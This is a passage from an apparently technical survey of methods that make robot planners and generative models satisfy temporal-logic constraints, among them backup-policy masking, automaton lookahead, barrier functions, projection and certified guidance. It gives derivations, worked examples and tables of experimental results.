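Yüksel and Aksaray avoid dead ends with a backup policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the formula. To test an action, their program simulates that action followed by the backup policy's actions until the end of the formula's horizon, the last step that can affect whether the formula holds. It joins this simulated future to the path already travelled and computes the exact robustness of the whole path. The action passes if the robustness is positive. The backup policy needs a record of progress, such as which regions the robot has already visited.

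In the charger example, suppose 10 steps have passed and the charger is still 30 steps away. The robot has 20 steps to spare, so every action passes and the main policy can keep looking for the TV remote. As the spare time runs out, fewer actions pass, until only those on the way to the charger are left. If the backup policy takes a detour and needs 40 steps instead of 30, the constraint takes effect 10 steps earlier than necessary. The test therefore rejects any action that the backup policy cannot recover from, even when a better policy could.

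Yüksel and Aksaray then look for the smallest change to the main policy that rules out the failing actions. Let $p_i$ be the policy's probability for action $i$, $q_i$ the new probability, and $J_i$ the result of the test, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

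$$\min_q \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i J_i = 1.$$

The constraint leaves no probability for actions that fail. Let $S$ be the set of actions that pass and $Z$ the total probability that the policy gave them. For any distribution that meets the constraint,

$$\sum_{i \in S} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i \in S} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i/Z} \;-\; \ln Z.$$

The sum on the right is the KL divergence between $q$ and the distribution $p_i/Z$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal, so the solution is

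$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{Z} \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad q_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is masking again, and the calculation justifies the ordinary rescaling, since any other way of sharing out the removed probability would change the policy more. The method differs from SafeDec in the test that decides which actions to mask. The same calculation would give soft guidance if $J_i$ were a graded score and the constraint only required its average to exceed a threshold. The solution would then have the form $q_i \propto p_i e^{\mu J_i}$, in which no action's probability drops to zero.

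Yüksel and Aksaray had FLaRe look for an alarm clock in a simulated house with one clock in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without constraints, the robot went straight to the bedroom. One formula required it to dock at a charger within 150 steps, stay there for 10 steps, and never enter the bedroom. It docked, then searched the bathroom and found the clock there. Another formula required it to check the stove before docking and to stay out of the bathroom instead of the bedroom. The robot went to the kitchen counter and turned towards the stove before docking, and later found the clock in the bedroom.

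A larger test required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps, in any order, and to keep out of two others while it looked for a laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray trained two backup policies by reinforcement learning, one with a method called TGPO and one with funnel-based rewards, and ran each combination 200 times. All 1,200 constrained runs satisfied the formula, and none of the unconstrained runs did. The share of runs that found the laptop was:

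| Backup policy | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Funnel-based | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| TGPO | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

Both backup policies gave perfect satisfaction, but the quality of the backup policy clearly matters. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the TGPO policy was more cautious, so fewer actions passed the test and the main policy had to change more. SPOC suffered most, probably because it learned only from demonstrations and copes badly when a constraint forces it into situations they didn't cover. All these runs used one house and one formula, so the losses may differ in size in other homes.

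### What the guarantee rests on

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that, under certain assumptions, their method always satisfies the formula. If the backup policy would succeed from the current state, its next action passes the test, so the robot has at least one permitted action. Every permitted action leads to a state from which the backup policy succeeded in simulation, so the same reasoning applies at each later step until the end of the horizon. If the main task finishes early, the backup policy takes over and completes the formula.

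The argument needs each of the following:

- The robot moves exactly as the simulation predicts. The test covers one simulated future per action, so it proves nothing about a robot whose wheels slip. If errors leave no action that passes, the program simply follows the backup policy and hopes for the best.
- The program knows the floor plan, the large obstacles and every region that the formula mentions, and none of them move. The robot may search for a laptop in an unknown place, but it cannot search for the charger. A rule about keeping away from people falls outside the proof.
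- The backup policy succeeds from the starting state. Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure this, but with exact dynamics a single simulation before departure is enough to check it.
- The backup policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Otherwise the future that passed the test might not be the one that follows. Yüksel and Aksaray ensure this by always taking its highest-rated action.

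When these assumptions hold, the perfect satisfaction rate in simulation follows from the proof. The rate is good evidence that the program works as intended, but it does not show how well the method would work on a real robot. The proof also covers only satisfying the formula, not completing the main task, as SPOC's results show.

### Why masking distorts the plans

Masking guarantees that the chosen actions are permitted, but it doesn't produce the plans that the original planner would have made if it happened to satisfy the formula. Suppose a planner chooses between two first actions with probability 0.5 each. After the first action, only 1% of its continuations satisfy the formula, and after the second, all of them do. Both actions can lead to success, so masking allows both and picks the first half the time. Among the planner's own satisfying plans, the first action is rare:

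$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.0099,$$

or about 1%. A masked planner therefore starts down the difficult route about 50 times too often. It then has to force its way through with continuations that it would hardly ever have chosen.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general rule. Let $h$ be the probability that the unmodified policy, left to continue by itself, ends up satisfying the formula. By Bayes' rule, the exact probability of an action $a$ after a history $x$ is

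$$P(a \mid x, \text{sat}) = P(a \mid x)\,\frac{h(x, a)}{h(x)}.$$

Masking replaces $h(x,a)$ with 1 whenever success is still possible. The two distributions agree at a given step only if $h$ is the same for all permitted actions. The paper proves that the KL divergence between them at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest $h$ to the smallest. In the example, this bound is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and the actual divergence is about 1.6.

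The derivation above shows that masking is the smallest possible change to each choice taken separately, not to the distribution over complete plans. Applied to complete plans, the same derivation gives the exact conditional distribution, which in the example has a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.505 \approx 0.68$ from the original planner. Masking has a divergence of 2.30 if a single later choice decides whether the plan succeeds. A backup policy does not help with this, because both first actions pass its test.

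The effect shows up clearly in language models. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a format that allowed only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. The model generated 0 as its first digit about half the time, and masking then forced it to complete the string as 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. For a robot, the equivalent might be a corridor where nearly all of the policy's usual actions break the rule.

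When satisfying plans are common, the program can easily sample exactly from the conditional distribution by drawing complete plans and discarding those that violate the formula. This takes about two draws on average in the example, but a thousand if only one plan in a thousand satisfies the formula. The program also needs to predict the whole run before the robot moves. Computing $h$ directly is intractable for a large network because each choice depends on everything before it. Park and colleagues estimate $h$ from earlier samples, lowering the estimate whenever a sample reveals a branch that mostly leads to violations. The estimate converges to the right answer, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that it can take thousands of samples to start converging.

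### Automata with lookahead

With an automaton for the formula, a program can look past the next step without a backup policy. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues) does this for task plans that a language model writes as text, one step at a time. After each proposed step, such as "Goto A_landmark", the program moves the automaton to its next state and checks whether any path still leads from there to success. If none does, it sets that step's probability to zero and draws again. In one example, the language model gives landmarks A, B and D probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.04. Going to A would make the formula impossible to satisfy, so the program removes it, which raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16.

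Wu and colleagues tested SELP on 500 drone navigation tasks and 500 tasks in which a robot arm sorts blocks, each with up to five constraints. Masking raised the share of plans that satisfied the instructions from 80.8% to 95.2% for the drone and from 69.6% to 93.6% for the arm. Planning took about twice as long (6.4 seconds for the drone), and the drone's safe plans took 7.6% longer to carry out. Some violations remained, at least partly because the separate language model that translates the user's instructions into the formula can make mistakes. The automaton also checks only the destinations, so it would not detect the drone crossing a forbidden room on the way.

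A plan can run out of steps even if every action it takes leaves success possible. A language model writing JSON, for example, can keep opening brackets, each of them allowed, until it has no space left to close them. Dang and colleagues prevent this with a backward pass through the automaton. With no steps left, only the accepting states are good. With one step left, a state is good if some symbol leads from it to an accepting state, and so on back to the beginning. The program then masks every symbol that would leave too few steps to reach an accepting state. For function calls in JSON, ordinary masking produced valid output 95.3% of the time, and the method with the backward pass did so 100% of the time. Ordinary masking slowed generation by 8%, and the method with the backward pass slowed it by 10%.

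The same calculation could find the dead ends in the charger example. If the robot's possible positions form a finite grid, the program can run the backward pass over every combination of position and automaton state. This would identify exactly the actions that leave the charger within reach, whereas a backup policy may reject some of them. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and the method still needs a correct map.

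A backward pass of this kind removes dead ends but doesn't correct the distortion, because it records only whether success is possible. Correcting the distortion requires adding up probabilities. Dang and colleagues approximate the language model with a much simpler statistical model, for which these sums are easy, and use the results to adjust each choice. This made generation 3 to 10 times slower than without constraints. On database queries, the method raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% when the program also resampled among eight partial outputs, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with a single output. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a lightweight correction for the same distortion.

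The sums can be exact for one kind of model, the diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each denoising step, predicting every position independently of the others. This makes ordinary masking unusable. If both "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, for example, a point is allowed in either position, so the model may choose one for each and write "..". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) shows that this independence also makes it possible to compute $h$.

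Let $p_i(v)$ be the predicted probability of symbol $v$ at position $i$, and let $\delta(s,v)$ be the automaton's next state after it reads $v$ in state $s$. The number $b_i(s)$ is the probability that the symbols after position $i$ lead from state $s$ to success. At the last position, it is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. The program works backward with

$$b_{i-1}(s) = \sum_v p_i(v)\, b_i(\delta(s, v)),$$

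and then chooses the symbols from left to right with probabilities proportional to $p_i(v)\, b_i(\delta(s,v))$.

Suppose the format allows only "1." and ".1". The model gives "1" and "." equal probability in the first position, and gives "." 99% and "1" 1% in the second. The chance of producing an allowed string is 99% after a "1" and 1% after a ".", so the program writes "1." 99% of the time and ".1" 1% of the time. Masking from left to right would produce each string half the time, which is the same error as in the two-action example.

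Dang and Ermon tested this on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. When Dream-7B sampled function calls at random, only 31.2% had a valid format and 22.3% were correct. With the automaton, all were valid and 69.0% were correct. A version that first chooses the automaton's state at the middle of the text and then fills in both halves in parallel added only 4% to the running time. The gain in accuracy depended on whether format was the main problem. On database queries, where Dream-7B always took its most probable choices, validity rose from 72.2% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%. A plan can likewise satisfy its specification and still fail at its task.

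The final text is certain to satisfy the constraint, but the sampling is exact only within each denoising step. Sampling exactly from the whole model, conditioned on satisfying the constraint, remains intractable. Exact sampling within a step also requires a deterministic automaton, because with a nondeterministic one, an output that succeeds along several paths is counted several times and becomes too likely. For some formulas, however, the deterministic automaton would be far too large, so a nondeterministic one has to be used.

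A task plan written as text fits this method well, because the automaton can read the steps directly. It does not carry over easily to a robot's movements, since the same command can lead into the kitchen from one spot and into the hall from another. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues use an approximate form of lookahead for this case. A learned model predicts the likely outcomes of each proposed action sequence $A$. From these predictions, the program computes the probability of each possible next automaton state $q'$ and scores the sequence by

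$$U(A) = \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid A)\,\gamma^{d(q')}.$$

Here $d(q')$ is the number of transitions from $q'$ to the nearest accepting state, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. States from which success is impossible count as zero. The robot executes the highest-scoring sequence, which steers it away from these states. This is not a hard constraint, because the robot executes the best proposal even when every proposal is likely to violate the formula.

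## Hard constraints on continuous trajectories

A planner like Diffuser generates continuous values for the whole plan at once, so it has no list of actions to mask. A program can still discard complete plans that violate the formula, but this is slow when few plans satisfy it. Other methods build the constraint into the sampling by correcting every denoising step, correcting the sampler's prediction of the finished plan, or restricting the random input that the sampler turns into a plan.

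### Correcting every denoising step

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a *control barrier function* $b$, which gives each state a number that is negative if the state breaks a rule and zero or positive otherwise. For example, $b$ could be the robot's signed distance from the edge of an obstacle. Engineers normally use such functions to limit how fast a robot may approach states that break the rule, but SafeDiffuser uses them to limit how denoising may move the states in a plan.

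Let $\bar u_k$ be the velocity at which an ordinary denoising step would move the planned state $x_k$. In its simplest form, SafeDiffuser replaces these velocities with the solution of

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_k \lVert u_k - \bar u_k \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(x_k)\cdot u_k + c\, b(x_k) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The program therefore makes the smallest change to each step that meets the condition.

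Suppose a wall stands at zero, the permitted side is $x \ge 0$, $b(x) = x$, and $c$ times the step size is 0.1. In each step, a planned state on the permitted side may then cover at most a tenth of its remaining distance to the wall, so a state at 0.5 metres can get no closer than 0.45 metres in one step and never crosses. A state at −1 metre must move at least to −0.9, then at least to −0.81. If it always moves by the minimum, it is still half a centimetre on the wrong side after 50 steps. This matters because denoising starts from random noise, which puts many planned states on the wrong side.

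Xiao and colleagues close this gap using the random noise in the sampler. If each step near the boundary has a probability $p$ of pushing the state across, then at least one of $j$ steps does so with probability $1-(1-p)^j$. They conclude that the plan satisfies the rule "with almost probability 1", but the probability could be well below 1. With $p = 0.1$ and 20 steps left, it is 88%. One of their variants, which has a cleaner proof, starts with a loosened limit that all the noisy states already meet, then tightens it to match the real limit at the last step. The states never leave the permitted side, as long as the denoising steps are small enough.

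In a simulated maze with two added obstacles, Diffuser's plans had margins of −0.98 and −0.89, while SafeDiffuser's were within a millionth of zero. The remaining violations probably come from numerical error. SafeDiffuser took about 0.11 seconds per denoising step, compared with 0.007 for Diffuser. The average task score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8, although scores varied widely between runs.

SafeDiffuser can express "always $b(x) \ge 0$" and such rules joined by "and". The function $b$ must be differentiable and can depend on speed. In one test, the height of a walking robot's head plus a multiple of its upward speed had to stay below the roof. The method cannot directly express "eventually at the charger", because that formula doesn't specify which state in the plan must be at the charger. A user could choose the step in advance, for example by requiring the robot to be at the charger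 at step 40 and outside the kitchen before that. This turns an "until" formula into separate conditions on each state, but it rules out plans that are at the charger only at other times.

### Plans that jump through obstacles

Because the barrier condition applies to each state separately, it can leave gaps between consecutive states in a plan. Suppose denoising is moving part of a path from one side of an obstacle to the other. States that reach the boundary get stuck there, while their neighbours end up on the far side. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. Such traps probably caused the jumps across blocks that made SafeDiffuser's plans fail in the LTLDoG experiments.

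Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, point out that the robot never executes the noisy intermediate plans, so these plans need no constraints. Their planner first generates a complete, unconstrained plan by flow matching, usually in a single step. It then corrects this plan in a second phase that runs from time 0 to time 1.

SafeFlowMatcher also changes the barrier condition so that violations end in finite time. Let $V$ be the amount by which a state falls short of a required safety margin. SafeDiffuser's condition makes $V$ shrink at least at the rate $cV$, which slows down as $V$ gets smaller, so $V$ may never reach zero. SafeFlowMatcher raises $V$ to a power below 1. With a square root, the condition becomes

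$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -c\sqrt{V}, \qquad \text{so } V = 0 \text{ by the time } t = \frac{2\sqrt{V_0}}{c},$$

where $V_0$ is the initial shortfall. With $V_0 = 1$ and $c = 10$, the correction takes at most a fifth of the second phase. Yang and colleagues also let the program relax the condition for a while at the start, which delays the deadline by the same amount. The user has to choose $c$ large enough to finish before time 1. The proof treats time as continuous, so a program that takes large steps may not achieve the result exactly.

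The guarantee still covers only the planned states, and the planned actions may not produce those states. *SAD-Flower* (2025) adds barrier conditions for the limits on the robot's actions and a condition that drives the mismatch between the planned states and the robot's dynamics to zero before sampling ends. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) guide the denoising with barrier functions and use a model predictive controller to refine the plan at every step. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, and also tested the method on a real robot arm.

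### Constraining only the finished plan

Another common approach is *projection*, which replaces a plan with the nearest one that meets the constraint. If the program projects only the finished plan, the result may look little like the training data. If it projects after every step, it forces noisy plans to satisfy a rule that only the finished plan has to satisfy. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, avoid both problems by applying the constraint to the sampler's prediction of the finished plan. With flow matching, where $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean plan, each step goes as follows:

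1. The sampler takes an ordinary step.
2. It estimates the finished plan $\bar x$ and the noise $\bar n$ from the result. The estimate $\bar x$ is an average over possible finished plans, like the one-point estimate in soft guidance.
3. An optimiser finds the plan $\hat x$ that minimises $C(\hat x) + w\lVert \hat x - \bar x\rVert^2$ subject to $h(\hat x) \le 0$. Here $C$ is an optional cost, such as the length of the path, $w$ sets how closely the plan must follow the sampler's own prediction, and $h$ expresses the constraint.
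4. The program mixes the noise back in, $x_t = t\,\hat x + (1-t)\,\bar n$, and continues from there.

At the last step $t = 1$, so the noise has zero weight and the output is $\hat x$ itself, which satisfies the constraint. The guarantee holds even if an early estimate runs through a pillar, since a poor early estimate affects only the quality of the plan. The guarantee requires that a satisfying plan exists and that the optimiser finds one. The formal statement includes only the first condition, and its proof assumes the second. General-purpose optimisers can fail when obstacles divide the space, so a program that enforces a hard constraint has to check the result and return no plan if the check fails.

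HardFlow can in principle enforce any STL formula, because $h$ can depend on the whole plan. For example, the constraint $h(\tau) = m - \rho(\tau)$ requires the robustness to be at least a small positive margin $m$. The optimiser needs useful gradients, so a smooth score that never exceeds the exact one, such as sparsemax, would be a natural choice. Li and colleagues did not test this approach. Their robot tasks required avoiding obstacles at every step and obeying dynamics fitted to the training data, and the goal was expressed as a cost or a fixed end point. Formulas with "eventually" or "or" would probably be harder, since the optimiser might settle on a time or a route for which it can find no valid plan.

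One task required a simulated robot arm to weave around six pillars and avoid obstacles that were not in its training data. Another required a ball to cross a maze with two added obstacles. The table gives the share of 50 executed runs that had no collisions.

| Method | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Flow model alone | 6% | 2% |
| Gradient guidance | 18% | 88% |
| Projection at every step | 46% | 22% |
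| Projection in the second half of sampling | 76% | 30% |
| HardFlow | 100% | 100% |

The proof covers only plans, so it does not guarantee these executed results. With 50 runs, a true failure rate of up to about 6% is still plausible. HardFlow took 0.19 seconds per plan for the arm, compared with 0.06 for the flow model alone. Li and colleagues also ran SafeFlowMatcher, which was safe in every maze run but in none of the arm runs. They attribute the arm results to the complicated shape of the free space between the obstacles.

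HardFlow's success depends heavily on staying close to the learned behaviour. Without the penalty for moving away from $\bar x$, only 10% of the arm's runs were safe. Optimising only the finished plan, also without the penalty, gave 4%. Those plans satisfied the constraints, but the robot could not follow them reliably. Drawing 64 plans and keeping the best valid one gave 50%. The constraint also has to be applied early enough. Starting it halfway through sampling still gave 100%, but starting it in the last fifth gave 84%.

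### Certified guidance

Giacomarra and colleagues restrict the model's random input and leave the sampling steps unchanged. Their method, certified guidance, works with any model that turns a random vector $z$ into a trajectory $G(z)$ without adding further randomness. They apply it to generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN produces the whole trajectory in one pass and is trained against a second network that compares its output with real examples. For diffusion, they use a deterministic sampler called DDIM, so the starting noise is the only random input.

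The probability that a plan satisfies the formula is then the probability of drawing a $z$ that leads to a satisfying plan. If a program can find a region where every $z$ does so, and draws only from that region, the probability is 1. Certified guidance builds such a region out of boxes:

1. The program draws a random $z$ and follows the gradient of the robustness $\rho(G(z))$ until it reaches an input $z^*$ whose plan satisfies the formula, preferably by a wide margin.
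2. It places a small box around $z^*$, which contains every input whose coordinates all lie within $\epsilon = 0.01$ of those of $z^*$.
3. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that every input in the box leads to a satisfying plan.
4. If the proof succeeds, the program increases $\epsilon$ by 0.005 and tries again. It stops when a proof fails or the box runs into an earlier one, and keeps the last box that passed.
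5. It repeats the search from new random inputs, for up to 20 boxes with a GAN and five with a diffusion model.

As written, the fourth step of the paper's pseudocode mistakenly tests the enlarged box that has just failed, so it would never keep any box.

The verifier is necessary because a box contains infinitely many inputs, so no set of test samples can cover them all. It computes bounds on the network's output over the whole box. The simplest method passes a range of values through each operation, but it treats repeated uses of a variable as unrelated. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, for example, it puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Giacomarra and colleagues found the resulting bounds too loose to be useful. They use CROWN, which bounds each operation by linear functions of the network's input, so the two copies of $x$ cancel.

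They add the STL formula to the network as a final computation that outputs 1 if the plan satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. If the lower limit on this output is 1 for a box of inputs, every input in the box produces a plan that satisfies the formula. If the lower limit is 0, the program rejects the box, even though the limit may be loose and all its inputs may produce satisfying plans.

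The last task is to sample from the boxes. The coordinates of $z$ are independent and normally distributed, so if box $i$ runs from $l_{ij}$ to $u_{ij}$ in coordinate $j$, its probability under the original distribution is

$$p(B_i) = \prod_j \big(\Phi(u_{ij}) - \Phi(l_{ij})\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The program picks a box with probability proportional to $p(B_i)$ and then draws each coordinate from a *truncated Gaussian*, a normal distribution cut off at the sides of the box. If two boxes have probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, it uses the larger one 75% of the time. Any two inputs inside the boxes keep the same relative likelihood as before.

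### What the certified models achieved

Certified guidance can handle any STL formula whose time windows fit within the plan, including "until", because the truth of such a formula depends on finitely many states. The verifier may still fail to prove it. Giacomarra and colleagues tested four tasks:

- In a U-shaped maze, the agent always had to keep away from the walls.
- At a crossroad, a car always had to stay on the road and had to turn left.
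- Among obstacles, an agent had to avoid them all and reach a destination.
- In a city, a drone always had to keep a safe distance from the buildings.

The formulas for the crossroad and the obstacles contain "eventually always in the target region", which constrains only the last state of a finite plan. Unlike the kitchen rule, none of the four formulas requires events to happen in a particular order.

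The table shows the share of generated plans that satisfied the formula. "Guided" plans come from a gradient search on the formula's robustness, which does not guarantee that the plans satisfy the formula.

| Model and task | Original | Guided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, maze | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GAN, crossroad | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| GAN, obstacles | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GAN, city | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
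| Diffusion, maze | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion, crossroad | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion, obstacles | 0.09 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Most of the original models' plans were unsafe, even though all the training paths among the obstacles satisfied the formula and none of those in the maze hit a wall. The models learned the general shape of the paths but were given no information about which areas to avoid. Removing violations from the training data therefore does not replace the need for a constraint on the output.

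The results for GANs and diffusion models are not directly comparable, because Giacomarra and colleagues tested the diffusion models on less demanding formulas and, in the maze and at the crossroad, on shorter plans.

### What the proof costs and what it covers

One run of the verifier took about two minutes for a GAN and 120 minutes for a diffusion model, and each enlargement of a box requires another run. To limit verification time, Giacomarra and colleagues used only six denoising steps, compared with SafeDiffuser's 256 in its maze. Verification time grows exponentially with the size of the diffusion model and its input, and they report no diffusion result for the three-dimensional city because verification required too much computation.

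Each proof also holds for only one starting condition, such as the robot's starting position. A robot that replans as it moves would need new boxes for every new position, which is impossible if each verification takes minutes or hours. Certified guidance therefore better suits a machine that repeatedly starts from the same place and follows each plan to the end.

The boxes cover only part of the valid inputs, and probably a tiny part. The GANs have roughly one input coordinate per plan step, or about 24 in the maze. A box that extends from −1 to 1 in every coordinate contains 68% of the distribution in one dimension but only about 0.01% in 24. Even 20 boxes of that size would contain at most 0.2% of the inputs, while 8% of the GAN's inputs in the maze lead to satisfying plans. Starting from $\epsilon = 0.01$, a box would need nearly 200 enlargements to become that large. If no box contains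 an input that produces a route to the left of an obstacle, the certified planner will never go left. This is a particular risk with the diffusion models, whose gradient searches kept ending in the same regions.

Giacomarra and colleagues state that certified plans are at least as likely as guided ones under the original input distribution. Their figures support this for the GANs but not for the diffusion models, whose certified inputs were less likely than the guided ones in all three tasks.

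Discarding plans that violate the formula is a serious alternative to certified guidance. Collecting 200 satisfying plans this way took about 3 seconds on average with the original GAN and about 15 with the original diffusion model, compared with half a second and 2 seconds for the certified versions. At these rates, the GAN's two-minute verification saves time overall only after about 9,600 plans from the same starting position, and the diffusion model's two-hour verification only after about 110,000. Discarding also returns only plans that satisfy the formula, and it can return any valid plan the model can generate. Certified guidance makes more sense when satisfying plans are extremely rare, or when the robot cannot wait for an unpredictable number of attempts. Guidance without a proof was by far the slowest, at 20 minutes for the GAN and an hour for the diffusion model, because it runs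 a new gradient search for every plan.

The probability of 1 applies to the generated trajectories, not to what the robot does when it tries to follow them. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) address execution more directly by verifying a network of at most 100 neurons that steers the robot along a fixed plan from the generative planner. They leave the planner itself unverified because, they note, verifiers can handle networks with a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions.

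For each time step, the verifier computes a box that contains every state the robot could reach from any starting point near the planned one, under any disturbance up to a given size. If all the boxes lie in the safe area and the last one lies inside the goal, the robot will arrive safely. Nath and colleagues build a library of verified plans in advance, and the robot chooses among them, imitating the original planner wherever that is safe. Their proofs cover only formulas that require reaching a goal while staying in a safe area. Unlike certified guidance, the proofs apply to the robot's actual motion if the model of its dynamics and the limit on disturbances are correct.

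## Long formulas: splitting into stages and training on formulas

Guiding a single sample becomes less reliable as the formula gets longer. The plan has to span the whole task, but the planner may have learned from much shorter recordings. These may include every stage without any one recording completing them all in the required order. Early choices can also prevent later stages from being completed. If the rough route that emerges during denoising visits the laundry room first, and the robot then can't reach the front door in time, small corrections won't help because the plan needs to swap the two visits.

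In *Zero-Shot Trajectory Planning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied Zhong and colleagues' robustness guidance to random STL formulas in three simulated mazes. The guidance produced no feasible plans in any maze for six of the nine types of formula, those with the most stages or conditions. Their own method splits the formula into stages, schedules them, and generates a short piece of trajectory for each.

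### Splitting the formula

The method reduces a formula to two kinds of requirement. A *reach* requirement names a condition that must hold at one step, and a *stay* requirement names a condition that must hold throughout a stretch of steps. Some of the times are still open at this point, so the program writes them as unknowns:

| Formula | Requirements | Unknown time |
|---|---|---|
| ◇ p over $[a,b]$ | reach p at step $t_1$ | $t_1$ between $a$ and $b$ |
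| □ p over $[a,b]$ | stay in p from step $a$ to step $b$ | none |
| p U q over $[a,b]$ | stay in p from step 0 to step $t_1$, and reach q at step $t_1$ | $t_1$ between $a$ and $b$ |

When one "eventually" contains another, the program adds the unknown time of the outer one to every time inside it. One of the maze formulas requires the agent to reach region 1 within 35 steps, region 2 between 35 and 45 steps after that, and region 3 10 to 30 steps later. With unknowns $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, the three visits happen at $t_1$, $t_1+t_2$ and $t_1+t_2+t_3$. If the program puts the first visit at step 30, the window for the second becomes steps 65 to 75.

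For formulas without "or", Liu and colleagues prove that a plan satisfies the formula exactly when some choice of the unknown times makes it meet all the requirements. To remove an "or", the program picks one alternative for the whole plan. "Always in the hall or the kitchen" becomes "always in the hall, or always in the kitchen", which rules out walking from one to the other. This can reject valid plans but never accepts an invalid one. A rule such as "always eventually at the charger" takes a lot of computation, because the program needs a separate reach requirement for every step in the window of the "always".

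### Scheduling the stages

The program then searches for an order for the visits and a time for each. It starts with the requirement that has the earliest possible time, picks a random point in the right region, and uses a small neural network to predict how many steps the trip will take. If the robot would arrive too late, the program tries other points and then other requirements. If nothing works, it backtracks and changes an earlier decision.

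Suppose a robot starts in the hall and has three errands, which it may do in any order:

| Errand | Permitted arrival |
|---|---|
| Collect the laundry | steps 0 to 60 |
| Answer the front door | steps 10 to 25 |
| Reach the charger and stay for 10 steps | steps 40 to 70 |

It must also keep out of the nursery throughout. The predicted trips take 20 steps from the hall to the laundry, 15 from the hall to the door, 15 between the laundry and the door, 20 from the laundry to the charger, and 30 from the door to the charger. The search goes as follows:

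1. The laundry has the earliest possible time, so the program schedules it first, at step 20.
2. From there, the robot would reach the door at step 35, which is ten steps too late.
3. The program tries the charger instead, at step 40. The door is now even further out of reach, so this branch fails too.
4. The program backtracks to the start and schedules the door first, at step 15.
5. The laundry follows at step 30 and the charger at step 50, both within their windows. The robot waits at the charger until step 60.

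Step 3 was wasted effort because the door was already out of reach. Such detours could waste a lot of effort when there are many independent errands, since ten errands can be done in about 3.6 million different orders.

### Generating and joining the segments

A diffusion model now generates one segment for each trip, covering steps 0 to 15, 15 to 30, and 30 to 50. The length of the starting noise sets the length of a segment, and the program fixes the segment's two ends by overwriting them after every denoising step, as Diffuser does. SafeDiffuser keeps each segment out of the nursery. The segments share their end points, so the program can join them into one plan and compute its exact robustness. For the maze formula that requires visiting three regions in order and avoiding two others, the joined plan had a robustness of 0.180, and the executed run had a robustness of 0.115.

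Liu and colleagues prove that the joined plan satisfies the formula if every segment reaches its end points on time and meets the stay requirements. The proof doesn't cover whether the robot can follow the plan. Most failures in their experiments came from segments that ran through walls or jumped too far between consecutive states. The table shows the share of executed runs in the large maze that satisfied the formula, with 150 formulas per row.

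| Formula | Guidance of one sample | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one region, avoid another | 34.7% | 92.0% |
| Reach two regions | 16.7% | 81.3% |
| Reach one region, but only after another | 26.7% | 79.3% |
| Reach three regions in order, avoid a fourth | no feasible plans | 79.3% |
| Reach four regions in order | no feasible plans | 69.3% |

Planning in stages was also much faster, taking 3 to 13 seconds per plan in this maze, compared with 55 to 136 for guidance. However, the test included only formulas that the method's scheduler could schedule, so the success rates leave out scheduling failures. In a simpler environment, a conventional optimiser with full knowledge of the dynamics identified the feasible formulas for seven of the nine types. The scheduler found a schedule for 80% to 98% of these, depending on the type, and 70% to 97% of the executed runs succeeded.

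Errors also add up over the stages. On single trips between random points in the large maze, the robot arrived on schedule 83.7% of the time. Four independent trips at that rate would all succeed only 49% of the time. The measured rate for four regions was higher, perhaps because the scheduler had screened out the hardest trips.

### Choosing the next stretch during execution

The robot in these experiments follows a fixed schedule, so it can't recover if someone moves it. *Diffusion Meets Options* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024), from the same team as LTLDoG, addresses this with a planner called DOPPLER. It works with *options*, the reinforcement learning term for short stretches of behaviour that a robot can choose as a unit.

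DOPPLER tracks which part of the formula remains to be satisfied. In one test, a four-legged robot had to avoid a table until it reached a screen, and then avoid the kitchen until it reached a door. Once it reached the screen, only the kitchen-and-door part remained. A diffusion model proposes a batch of options from the current state, and a second network, the critic, estimates how much each would help satisfy the remaining formula. The robot executes the option the critic rates highest, and DOPPLER updates the formula and chooses again.

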